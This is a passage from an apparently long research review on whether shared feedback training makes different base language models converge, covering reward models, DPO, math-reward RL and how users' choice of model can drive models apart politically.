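| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | More than 630,000 pairs | Remains large |

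In the researchers' experiments, removing most of the gap between Llama and Gemma seemed to take about 100,000 preference pairs or more. The source of the data made little difference. But every run went through its data twice, so a larger dataset also meant more training. Models trained for about 13,000 steps on the largest sample and about 1,600 on the smallest, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they needed more varied evidence or just more updates.

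The reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and on Skywork its gap with the others did not narrow and, if anything, widened. Christian and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory, but it means that the figure of 100,000 pairs applies to two particular models, not to reward models in general.

The models trained on more than 630,000 pairs kept the part of the language model that generates text, and their training loss included a term to preserve that ability. Christian and colleagues note that this could also preserve the starting model's biases, much as a KL penalty would. The large remaining gap is therefore weak evidence about reward models trained in the usual way.

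Some differences between reward models may come from the random seed used in pretraining rather than the documents. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models whose pretraining runs used different seeds. When two such models each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's replies. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed substantially more often. The contrast between Llama and Gemma is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though, because it appears across several versions and sizes of each.

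### Assistants trained on the same preferences

Two assistants could behave alike even if their reward models differed. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, trained assistants from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on preference data from either UltraFeedback, which contains ratings by an AI, or HH-RLHF, which contains human judgments, and used either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. Each combination had one pass of instruction tuning on the preferred answers, then one pass of preference training.

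The researchers tested the models on tact. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The model is given the expert's star rating and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative, to being kind and to how it would come across. Another parameter describes the impression the speaker wants to make, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative.

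The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Both models gave more weight to information after training on UltraFeedback than after training on HH-RLHF, and HH-RLHF made both give more weight to kindness. But their overall profiles did not converge, and Qwen remained the more informative of the two with either dataset and either method.

The one exception was the impression parameter, which PPO brought to about 0.7 in all four of its combinations. Under DPO, Qwen ended near 1 and Llama was more balanced. One possible reason is that Murthy and colleagues set τ to 0.001 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, though the two values aren't directly comparable because PPO used scores from a separate reward model with its own scale. Even under PPO, the models differed in how much weight they gave to information and to how they would come across.

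More training on the same kind of data might not have helped. *Value Drifts* (2025) trained all model parameters for three passes over the same two datasets, which addresses some of the doubts about LoRA and single-pass training. After instruction tuning, PPO, DPO and a related method called SimPO barely changed the models' stances on subjects such as abortion. The formula for the best distribution would predict this if the comparisons seldom favored one stance over another.

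In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three true base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, on data that directly addressed the opinions they measured. The training examples came from survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. The researchers varied the share of examples that followed each group. When tested on reworded training questions, all three models favored the group with more examples by more than its share of the data. The size of this excess depended more on the choice and order of training methods than on the base model. The data had less influence on questions that the training hadn't covered.

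Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could erase an existing difference. They made eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B whose rates of agreement with Democratic rather than Republican answers ranged from 0% to 99%. A second round of instruction tuning could bring every copy to even agreement with a mixture that was 40% to 60% Democratic. DPO on an evenly mixed dataset left the copies close to where they had started. Bringing the most extreme copies to even agreement with DPO required a clear majority of examples from the opposing party.

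This is roughly what the mathematics predicts. Instruction tuning trains a model to reproduce the answers in the data, whatever it preferred before, whereas DPO leaves the model's original odds unchanged when the examples cancel out. The same opinions can therefore make models converge if developers present them as example answers, but leave the models different if developers present them as comparisons. However, the copies differed only in their earlier fine-tuning, and differences from pretraining could be harder to erase.

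### Swapping instruction data between models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the influence of pretraining with that of instruction data. In a design they call cross-tuning, they trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They used no preference data, so the results bear only indirectly on preference training.

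They then measured 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model what share of a company's testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In a second version, they first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. A model that chooses a higher share in the second version shows the bias. Each model's scores on all 32 tests formed its bias profile.

Pretraining had a larger effect on the models' profiles than instruction data did. The average distance between profiles was 1.18 for models from the same base model and 1.33 for models from different ones. It was 1.24 for models with the same instruction data and 1.28 for models with different data. The groups still overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

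On one test, tuning on the same data appears to have made the models less alike. The test measures how much a model relies on whether the conclusion is believable when it judges logically valid arguments. Before instruction tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After tuning on Tulu-2, their averages were −0.20 and 0.08, and after tuning on Flan they were −0.23 and 0.10. The gap grew from 0.07 to about 0.3 with either dataset. Itzhak and colleagues chose this test because earlier tuned versions of the two models had moved in opposite directions on it, so it isn't typical of the 32 tests.

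The repeated runs also showed how much chance can matter. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on a test of preference for the status quo. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their own runs, which makes the runs repeatable but doesn't show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

### Models that differ only in their pretraining text

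OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, and so do Llama, Gemma and Qwen to varying degrees. To isolate the effect of pretraining text, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started from one OLMo-2-1B checkpoint taken partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They made six copies and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They trained one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety material, including harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then gave all six the same instruction tuning and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

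After instruction tuning, the web and safety copies differed by about one percentage point in how often they refused harmful requests, and the safety copy never had the higher rate. DPO on the same comparisons then moved the two models apart, reducing the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The 8.2-point difference between these reductions had a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three seeds.

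This is consistent with the formula, by which two models with the same odds and the same reward should end up alike. The models could have had equal refusal rates overall but different odds on individual requests. They could also have learned different things from the same comparisons, most of which were not about refusing. Developers who find no difference between two models after instruction tuning therefore can't assume that shared preference data will keep them alike.

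The effect appeared only when the safety text came last, and it nearly vanished when that text amounted to a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier pretraining. The main experiment used about 1%, which would be 40 billion tokens for a model pretrained on four trillion. Lu and colleagues also found the effect in a second small model, Pythia-1B.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. In this experiment, post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them.

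### Permanent gaps and slow merging

A gap that remains at the end of an experiment may be permanent, or it may still be closing slowly, as it was for the two learners with strong priors about a coin.

The gap between the models stopped narrowing after 4,000 steps on Skywork, but this doesn't show that the gap is permanent. Slowly converging models could have produced much the same curve, because few new pairs remained. At 16 pairs per step, the models had by then seen about 64,000 of the 77,000 pairs, and after the remaining 13,000 the training only repeated earlier ones. If the gap had been shrinking in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of different pairs seen, those 13,000 would have reduced it by only about a sixth. Repeated pairs give even an ideal Bayesian learner no further evidence.

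The result for 106,000 pairs suggests that Llama and Gemma converge slowly, while the result for Qwen suggests that more data of the same kind doesn't close some gaps. Coverage may explain this, since comparisons of long answers about cooking or programming reveal little about whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love". Reward models have to generalize to questions like that, and models with different pretraining may keep generalizing differently however many cooking comparisons they are trained on.

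To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to train all the parameters of several base models on millions of comparisons, using each comparison once and holding the learning rate constant. They would also need to repeat every run with several seeds, because comparing runs from the same base model shows how much disagreement arises by chance. If the gap between different base models roughly halves each time the data double, the models are converging slowly. If the gap stops shrinking before it reaches the chance level, more data of that kind won't close it. The researchers could then add comparisons between one-word answers. If those closed the gap on new questions with one-word answers, the gap had remained only because the original data didn't cover such questions.

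For assistants, the same experiment would also have to vary the penalty, because the penalty alone can preserve the ratio of two models' odds. Running the experiment at several values of τ would show how much of the gap the penalty maintains. The tests should also include long answers, since nearly all the evidence so far comes from single words, multiple-choice questions and refusals. Most of the models that researchers trained also had fewer than ten billion parameters.

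## Experiments that give different base models the same reinforcement learning reward

In mathematics, a program can supply the reward for reinforcement learning, giving 1 if the model's final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. This is a clean test of how much the starting model matters, because the target is the same for every model and doesn't depend on a learned reward model that could inherit biases. Many of these experiments also start from true base models. But each model usually learns only from its own answers, and the reward doesn't specify how to reach the solution. Two models can therefore converge in accuracy and still use different methods.

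### One reward, two base models

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way. Each model wrote 16 answers to every math problem, and training made the correct ones more probable, without a KL penalty. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose substantially on both easy and hard tests. Llama typically began with a final answer in a box, then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores rose only slightly on most tests and fell on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

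For other pairs of models, the same kind of reward can narrow the gap on one test but not on another. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with a reward for correct answers. The table compares two of them on GSM8K and on MATH500, which uses competition problems.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen-2.5-7B, before and after | Gap in percentage points |
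|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7% → 79.2% | 88.2% → 91.7% | 48.5 → 12.5 |
| MATH500 | 13.6% → 23.0% | 64.6% → 78.2% | 51.0 → 55.2 |

Qwen had little room to improve on GSM8K. On MATH500, both models' odds of a correct answer roughly doubled, so Qwen's odds stayed about 12 times Llama's.

This comparison is not strictly controlled, because Llama trained on easier problems and with a simpler prompt. Zeng and colleagues matched the problems to each model because Mistral-7B seldom earned a reward when trained on the hardest ones, and its answers grew longer without getting better. Qwen-2.5-7B improved most on those same problems. Training every model on identical problems could therefore have left the weaker models even further behind.

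### When a model rarely produces the rewarded behavior

Llama may have fallen behind because of a difference that existed before reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, they can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen was much more likely to check its results and to abandon an approach that wasn't working.

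The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of backtracking before the reinforcement learning, and it matched or overtook Qwen. Examples that combined several such habits worked as well when all their solutions were wrong as when they were correct, so Llama hadn't simply learned correct answers from them. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left its score at about 30% to 35%. The reward could strengthen backtracking only after Llama had started doing it.

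In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied how likely models were to produce the rewarded output before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned some copies to make one exact movie quotation more likely, then rewarded all the models for producing it.

| Starting models | Probability of the quotation before training, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-1.5B | Probability after training | Gap |
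|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.5% and 0.3% | 99.9% and 0.7% | 0.03 → 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned on the quotation | 28.8% and 8.0% | 99.6% and 92.5% | 0.21 → 0.07 |

The same reward drove the unmodified models almost as far apart as possible and brought the fine-tuned ones together. With a small τ, the formula for the best distribution would put all four models near 100%. The unmodified Qwen2-1.5B was still far from that when training stopped, because it had rarely written the quotation and so had rarely earned a reward.

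Partial credit can help a model overcome this obstacle. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.5% to 10% with the all-or-nothing reward, and to nearly 50% when the reward depended on how closely its text resembled the quotation. On one competition problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 4% to 10% with the all-or-nothing reward and to 92% with credit for intermediate steps. But when Clay and colleagues had first trained the model away from the correct answer, it failed in all 128 test attempts with either reward. To give partial credit, they also had to know in advance which steps led to the solution, which is harder for a large set of problems.

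### Success over many attempts as a predictor

If rare successes matter, a model's score with one attempt per problem is a poor guide to what it can learn. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time and one that solves it 0.01% of the time would both score close to zero on a single attempt. But in 32 attempts, the first has about a 28% chance of solving the problem at least once, while the second has about a 0.3% chance.

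In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. They measured the share of test problems that each checkpoint could solve within 1, 8 or 32 attempts. Checkpoints that solved a larger share before reinforcement learning generally solved a larger share afterward.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised a checkpoint's single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. For checkpoints trained on between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, so two copies of the same checkpoint could end up with very different accuracy.

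The content of the pretraining text mattered more than the size of the model. On competition problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the number of parameters did. However, all these models were pretrained with similar recipes, so this may not hold between families as different as Llama and Qwen.

Wang and colleagues also found that a model's pretraining data can matter more than its score before reinforcement learning. When they continued Llama-3.2-3B's pretraining on 20 billion tokens from MegaMath-Web-Pro, a refined collection of mathematical web pages, reinforcement learning then produced large gains. With the same amount from another mathematical collection, FineMath-4plus, the gains were marginal and the repetition remained. In a longer run, checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion extra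 tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it.

The final recipe used 220 billion extra tokens and produced three Llama variants, trained on long worked solutions, short ones or a mixture. After reinforcement learning, the variant trained on long solutions matched Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two came close. The reward closed the gap between Llama and Qwen only after training Llama on much more mathematics, some of it written by stronger reasoning models, so the convergence came at least as much from pretraining text as from feedback.

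### Similar scores, different methods

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, chose all the text their models were pretrained on, so they could trace a model's method back to its pretraining. They pretrained small models on general mathematical text and on collections of solved problems with recognizable formats. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 use ordinary language. They then rewarded correct answers to GSM8K questions, whatever their format. In most runs, nearly all of a model's answers soon followed a single format.

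| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Main format after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times | TinyGSM code |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 150 million | All three collections | TinyGSM code |
| 1 billion | All three collections | Ordinary language |

The models in the first two rows began with a similar mix of formats. The first wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. The second settled on OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and it finished with a lower score than the first. The billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language even though that had been its rarest format. A model doesn't always settle on the format that was most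 common at the start, or on the one that was most accurate, so we can't predict from these measurements alone whether two models will choose the same method.

The first two models often wrote answers in both code formats, so a lack of sampling doesn't explain these results. The exact optimum doesn't explain them either, because it would keep correct answers in the two formats in their original proportions, whereas training nearly eliminated one format. Raising τ from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language answers in the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections, with little effect on its final accuracy.

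Models' problem-solving methods can also become more alike. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify habits such as checking and backtracking in the models' answers to olympiad problems. The share of Mistral-Small-24B's answers with these habits rose from almost zero to about half. Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B already showed strong reasoning habits at the start and barely changed, so Mistral-Small-24B seems to have moved toward them. Mistral-7B never developed such habits, yet its GSM8K score rose from 21% to 75%.

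*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also reports that training brought two models' methods closer together. Rewarding correct answers on logic puzzles made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often in its reasoning, while Llama almost never used code before or after training.

Similar written reasoning may be weak evidence of a similar method, because the reasoning doesn't always affect the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found tasks on which models improved about as much when they trained without writing reasoning as when they trained with it.

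### Identical answers and random rewards

In all these experiments, the models learned from different answers because each wrote its own. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference. The researchers took two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after the developers had switched to more carefully selected text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to arithmetic problems. The researchers stored these answers, gave them random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. They ran 16 pairs of runs for each set of answers, with 500 updates per run.

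| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Average accuracy of the earlier checkpoint | Average accuracy of the later checkpoint | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2.5% → 3.1% | 13.5% → 18.0% | 11.0 → 14.9 |
| Later | 2.5% → 5.4% | 13.5% → 27.2% | 11.0 → 21.8 |

On average, identical feedback moved the two models further apart. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, so an ideal Bayesian learner that knew this would have ignored them. Both models trained on the same stored answers, so the divergence must have come from differences in how they responded to the same updates, not from different sampling.

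Results varied widely between runs. In one run, the later checkpoint reached 80% after learning from answers that the earlier one had written, while the earlier checkpoint never finished above 14%. The later checkpoint was also unusually responsive. In a separate test, Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to twelve checkpoints from this later stage of training, each learning from its own answers. This checkpoint had the largest average gain, 26.8 points, while the worst-performing one lost an average of 11.8.

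When trained on its own answers with correct rewards, the earlier checkpoint rose from 2.5% to 82% on average. It could learn the task but needed informative feedback. Even with correct rewards, models with the same starting score can end up with different results. Two other OLMo-2 checkpoints both began at 3.5%, and their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

Interest in random rewards began with a large difference in how they affected different model families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but barely helped Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and found the same contrast.

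Memorization may explain part of the difference between Qwen and Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B only 3.8%. Comparisons between the two on this test may therefore partly measure how well training helps Qwen recall problems it has already seen. Memorization can't fully explain the results of Mao and colleagues, because they generated new problems.

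Clay and colleagues link the effect of random rewards to the range of prompts used in training. Training with random rewards on 100 math problems improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores but cut an instruction-tuned OLMo 3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%. They argue that training on so few problems reinforces what each model already tends to do, which helps only if those tendencies are good. With 10,000 varied prompts, the benefit to Qwen largely disappeared.

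### Repeated rounds of human feedback

None of these experiments tests whether online RLHF makes different base models behave more alike from one round to the next. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) instead measured the gap between a learned reward model and the "gold" reward function it was meant to imitate. This gap shrank over several rounds when the researchers trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, although later rounds reduced it less.

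If two companies' reward models approached the same preferences in this way, the companies would optimize more similar rewards, but their assistants could still differ. In that study, the assistant restarted from the same instruction-tuned model in every round. If each company did this with its own model, the KL penalty could preserve a difference between their assistants even if the rewards became identical.

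Unlike a check for correct answers, human comparisons let a model start learning before it writes a good answer, because a rater can prefer the better of two bad ones. Partial credit did much the same for Clay and colleagues' models. Online RLHF might therefore close some gaps that an all-or-nothing reward leaves open, provided each model's answers vary enough for raters to see an improvement.

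## Users who choose their model, and models trained on their own audience

In the training experiments so far, researchers decided which feedback each model received. In a market, this depends on users' choices, because each company gets feedback mainly from people who chose its model. Two companies can therefore start with similar models and serve the same public, but train on feedback from different people.

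### Services that learn from the users they attract

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies groups of users who divide their time among several services. Each group shifts its time toward services where its average loss is lower. This loss measures how badly a service's model predicts what the group wants. In one standard version, a group multiplies its share of time at each service by $e^{-\gamma\times\text{loss}}$, where γ sets how quickly users move, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. Each service retrains its model to reduce the average loss of its current users. Neither the users nor the services plan ahead, and the services don't know which group a user belongs to.

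For example, suppose half of the public wants brief answers, at 0 on a scale of detail, and half wants detailed ones, at 1. A user's loss is the squared distance from their ideal. Service 1 starts with 55% of the brief group's time and 45% of the detailed group's, and service 2 has the rest. The best level of detail is then 0.45 for service 1's users and 0.55 for service 2's. The brief group is slightly better off with service 1, so it spends more of its time there, and service 1's answers become briefer. With γ = 1, the two groups separate in about nine rounds.

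| Round | Time each group spends with the service that suits it better | Detail, service 1 and service 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 66% | 0.34 and 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 81% | 0.19 and 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 99% | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.01 |

The gap between the services grows from 0.10 to 0.98. Its final size depends on how much the groups differ. The initial difference between the services only determines which service gets which group.

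If each group spends a fraction $a$ of its time with the service that suits it, and both services have retrained, the average loss is $a(1-a)$. This is highest at an even split and zero when each group uses only one service. More generally, for any fixed set of models, the average loss is linear in how users divide their time. Retraining gives the lowest of these lines at every division, and the lower edge of a set of straight lines can only bend downward. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where no group divides its time.

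Neither rule can raise the total loss. Dean and colleagues used this to show that an equilibrium can be asymptotically stable only if it is a local minimum of the total loss where each group uses a single service, though one service may have several groups. Asymptotically stable means that the system returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. In the example, an even split with both services at 0.5 is also an equilibrium, but the slightest imbalance starts the separation.

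The paper's abstract says that asymptotically stable equilibria always have this form, but its appendix contains an exception. A group can remain divided if each service it uses is already ideal for it. A tiny change in what users want can destroy such an equilibrium.

### Whether specialization helps users

Dean and colleagues count this separation as good for users because it lowers their losses. A single service in the example would settle at 0.5 and give everyone a loss of 0.25, while two specialized services bring the loss close to zero. When a service that suits one of its groups imperfectly splits into two identical ones, a small disturbance sends the system toward a lower total loss. In the simulations, adding services reduced the total loss but left some groups worse off.

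The process can also get stuck at a poor division. Suppose three groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the public and have ideal points of 0, 1 and 5. The best arrangement for two services puts the two large groups together and gives the small one its own service, for an average loss of about 0.23. But if the small group starts out sharing a service with the group at 1, that arrangement is also stable, with an average loss of about 1.31. The small group has a loss of 10.7 but doesn't switch, because its loss at the other service would be even higher.

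These losses cover only the users each service has. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, studied how each model would perform for the whole public. In their setup, some choices follow fixed preferences, such as brand loyalty, and the rest go to whichever service predicts best. They proved that if at least half of the choices follow fixed preferences, a service can end up with a model that is arbitrarily bad for the public as a whole, even when one model could serve everyone well, because the service gets no data from the users its model would serve badly. If most choices depend on prediction quality, the market may have several possible end points, and the starting models can determine which one it reaches.

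Their remedy is for a service to train partly on its competitors' answers. In a test on census data, the service sent each question to the competitor that such users preferred. Its accuracy in predicting employment across the whole population rose from about 60% to 78%, close to that of a model trained on everyone's data. About 50 questions gave most of the benefit. The test used simulated user preferences, but the result suggests that this training could counteract some of the separation that user choice creates.

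### Political identity and the choice of model

Törnberg and colleagues applied this idea to politics. If Democrats and Republicans choose different models, and each model learns from its own users, the models may diverge and attract audiences that are even more one-sided. They call this a "centrifugal alignment spiral". The spiral requires that political identity affects which model people choose, that feedback from different audiences changes the models, and that users respond to those changes.

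For the first requirement, they drew on a separately reported experiment by Michael Heseltine and colleagues, in which 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose one to use. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the initial task and 19.9 points in a later task where participants were paid for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Overall, 71% of participants returned to a model they had preferred earlier, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The rate was about 65% when the researchers hid the models' names and 77% when they showed them, so brand loyalty explains only part of the tendency to return.

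Other studies have found similar sorting. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let people choose between two fact-checking chatbots after seeing examples of the news outlets each would consult. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning one attracted 64.2% of conservatives. Both bots ran on GPT 5.1, and their slant came from instructions and a restricted list of sources, not from feedback training.

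Sorting also occurs outside experiments. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, analyzed about 1.67 million fact-checking requests on the social network X. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

### Opposite audiences, identical models

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues made two identical copies of each of three models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B), all of which had already been post-trained. For each of 500 survey questions with large partisan differences, the model wrote eight answers, which 50 simulated users then compared. For one copy, 90% of these users were Democrats and 10% were Republicans. For the other, the shares were reversed. The researchers trained both copies using DPO with LoRA.

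They then asked each pair 160 new questions, again chosen for their large partisan differences. Averaged over five runs, the two copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs for a given model would be 1 in 32.

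In a stricter test, the researchers removed a whole topic, such as economic policy or foreign policy (which had only eight test questions), from the training questions and tested the copies only on that topic. Averaged over four topics, the copies of Qwen still differed on 39.8% of questions with one prompt format and 33.7% with another. They also kept roughly two thirds or more of the partisan difference seen when training covered all topics. Mistral's partisan difference carried over reliably only to economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies gave different answers on the removed topics, but not always in the expected political direction. Feedback on some political questions can therefore change a model's answers to others, though the effect varies by model.

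This experiment is the mirror image of giving the same feedback to different models. For two models with the same τ, the formula for the best distribution gives

$$\frac{\text{odds}_1\text{ after}}{\text{odds}_2\text{ after}}=\frac{\text{odds}_1\text{ before}}{\text{odds}_2\text{ before}}\times e^{(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)/\tau},$$

where $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the reward advantages of answer A in the two models' feedback. With shared feedback, the last factor is 1 and, as before, the ratio doesn't change. With identical starting models, the first ratio on the right is 1 and only the difference in feedback matters. Törnberg and colleagues showed that different feedback can separate identical models. It doesn't follow that shared feedback would bring different models together.

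The simulated feedback was stronger than real feedback would be, because a simulated Republican always preferred the available answer with the most support among Republicans, so a 55–45 split within the party became unanimous. But training stopped far short of the optimum. At the optimum with τ = 0.1, the value used here, even a 60–40 audience would move a copy from 50% to 98% on a two-answer question, and the opposite audience would move the other copy to 2%. Lighter training on the same 90–10 audiences separated the copies on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how much a developer trains, and these percentages can't serve as estimates for commercial models.

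### Pooling the feedback

Törnberg and colleagues tested a remedy on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, using 20 simulated users per question. They replaced part of the feedback each copy received from its own audience with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies differ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
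| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row comes from a single run, but a companion experiment that varied the number of simulated users gives some idea of how much results vary by chance. With separate audiences, the copies differed on 20.6% of questions with 10 users per question, 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The 20-user run differs from the first row of the table only in its random seed, yet its result is five points below that row's 31.9%. Chance could therefore account for much of the apparent effect of adding users, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 31.9% to 3.8%.

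The main experiments included no pairs trained on the same mix of feedback, so the fully pooled pair is the best available guide to how much of the 12% to 41% came from chance. Its copies learned from separate random samples of the same population and differed on only 3.8% of questions. But that was a different, smaller model, and conflicting opinions in the pooled feedback may have moved it less in any direction.

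The pooled copies also started out identical, so this experiment shows only that pooling kept them similar. Researchers could test whether pooling makes different models converge by giving Qwen and Mistral the same pooled feedback and measuring how much they differ before and after training.

### Simulating choice and training together

Törnberg and colleagues simulated what happens when users' choices and the models' training influence each other repeatedly, which neither experiment shows. Their simulation places 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users cluster around −0.4 and 0.4, while the models start near zero. In every round, each user picks a model, usually one with a similar position. Each model then moves 5% of the way toward the average feedback of its audience and 1% of the way back toward zero.

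The models separate only if political fit affects users' choices strongly enough. Suppose there are two models, at −0.1 and 0.1. With the main simulation's sensitivity of 4, most users pick the nearer model about 69% of the time. The right-hand model's audience has an average position of about 0.16, and the model moves outward to 0.102. With a sensitivity of 2, most users pick the nearer model 60% of the time, the audience's average is 0.08, and the model moves inward to 0.098. The models move apart when the sensitivity is above about 3.

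The human experiment doesn't determine this sensitivity, because a given partisan gap could mean that users care strongly about small political differences or weakly about large ones. Under two assumptions about how different the models seem to users, the 10.3-point gap implies a sensitivity of about 1 or 2, and the 19.9-point gap implies about 2 or 4. Only the estimate of 4 is above the dividing line. A habit of returning to the same model strengthens the separation and can push a borderline case over the line. Törnberg and colleagues conclude that plausible values lie on both sides of the line and that the spiral is not inevitable.

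At a sensitivity of 4, the four models moved apart and their audiences became more politically distinct. The models' initial and final positions correlated at 0.974, so a model that began slightly to the left usually ended further left. In a real market, pretraining could produce these initial differences.

To check the cause, the researchers let users choose as before but randomly reassigned their feedback among the models. This largely eliminated the separation, as did giving every model the same pooled feedback. Strengthening the pull toward zero from 1% to 5% also reduced the separation. According to the simulation's equations, the stronger pull raises the dividing line to nearly 5.

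With pooled feedback, the gap between any two simulated models shrinks by 6% per round, whatever their starting positions, because they all move toward the same two points. The simulation therefore assumes that shared feedback makes different models converge. Real preference training may not work this way if each company penalizes departures from its own reference policy.

The last step of the spiral also hasn't been tested directly. Different people choose different existing AI systems, but nobody has shown that they notice the differences that feedback training creates and choose based on them. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies.

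### Whose preferences a common target would follow

Pooled feedback gives all models a common stable signal, but someone has to decide what to include. Suppose 60% of the public prefers answer A and 40% prefers B. With τ = 0.1, models that start from even odds would again give A 98% of the time at the optimum. The models would agree, but the minority would rarely get the answer it prefers. With a larger τ, the models would give B more often, but they would also keep more of their original tendencies.

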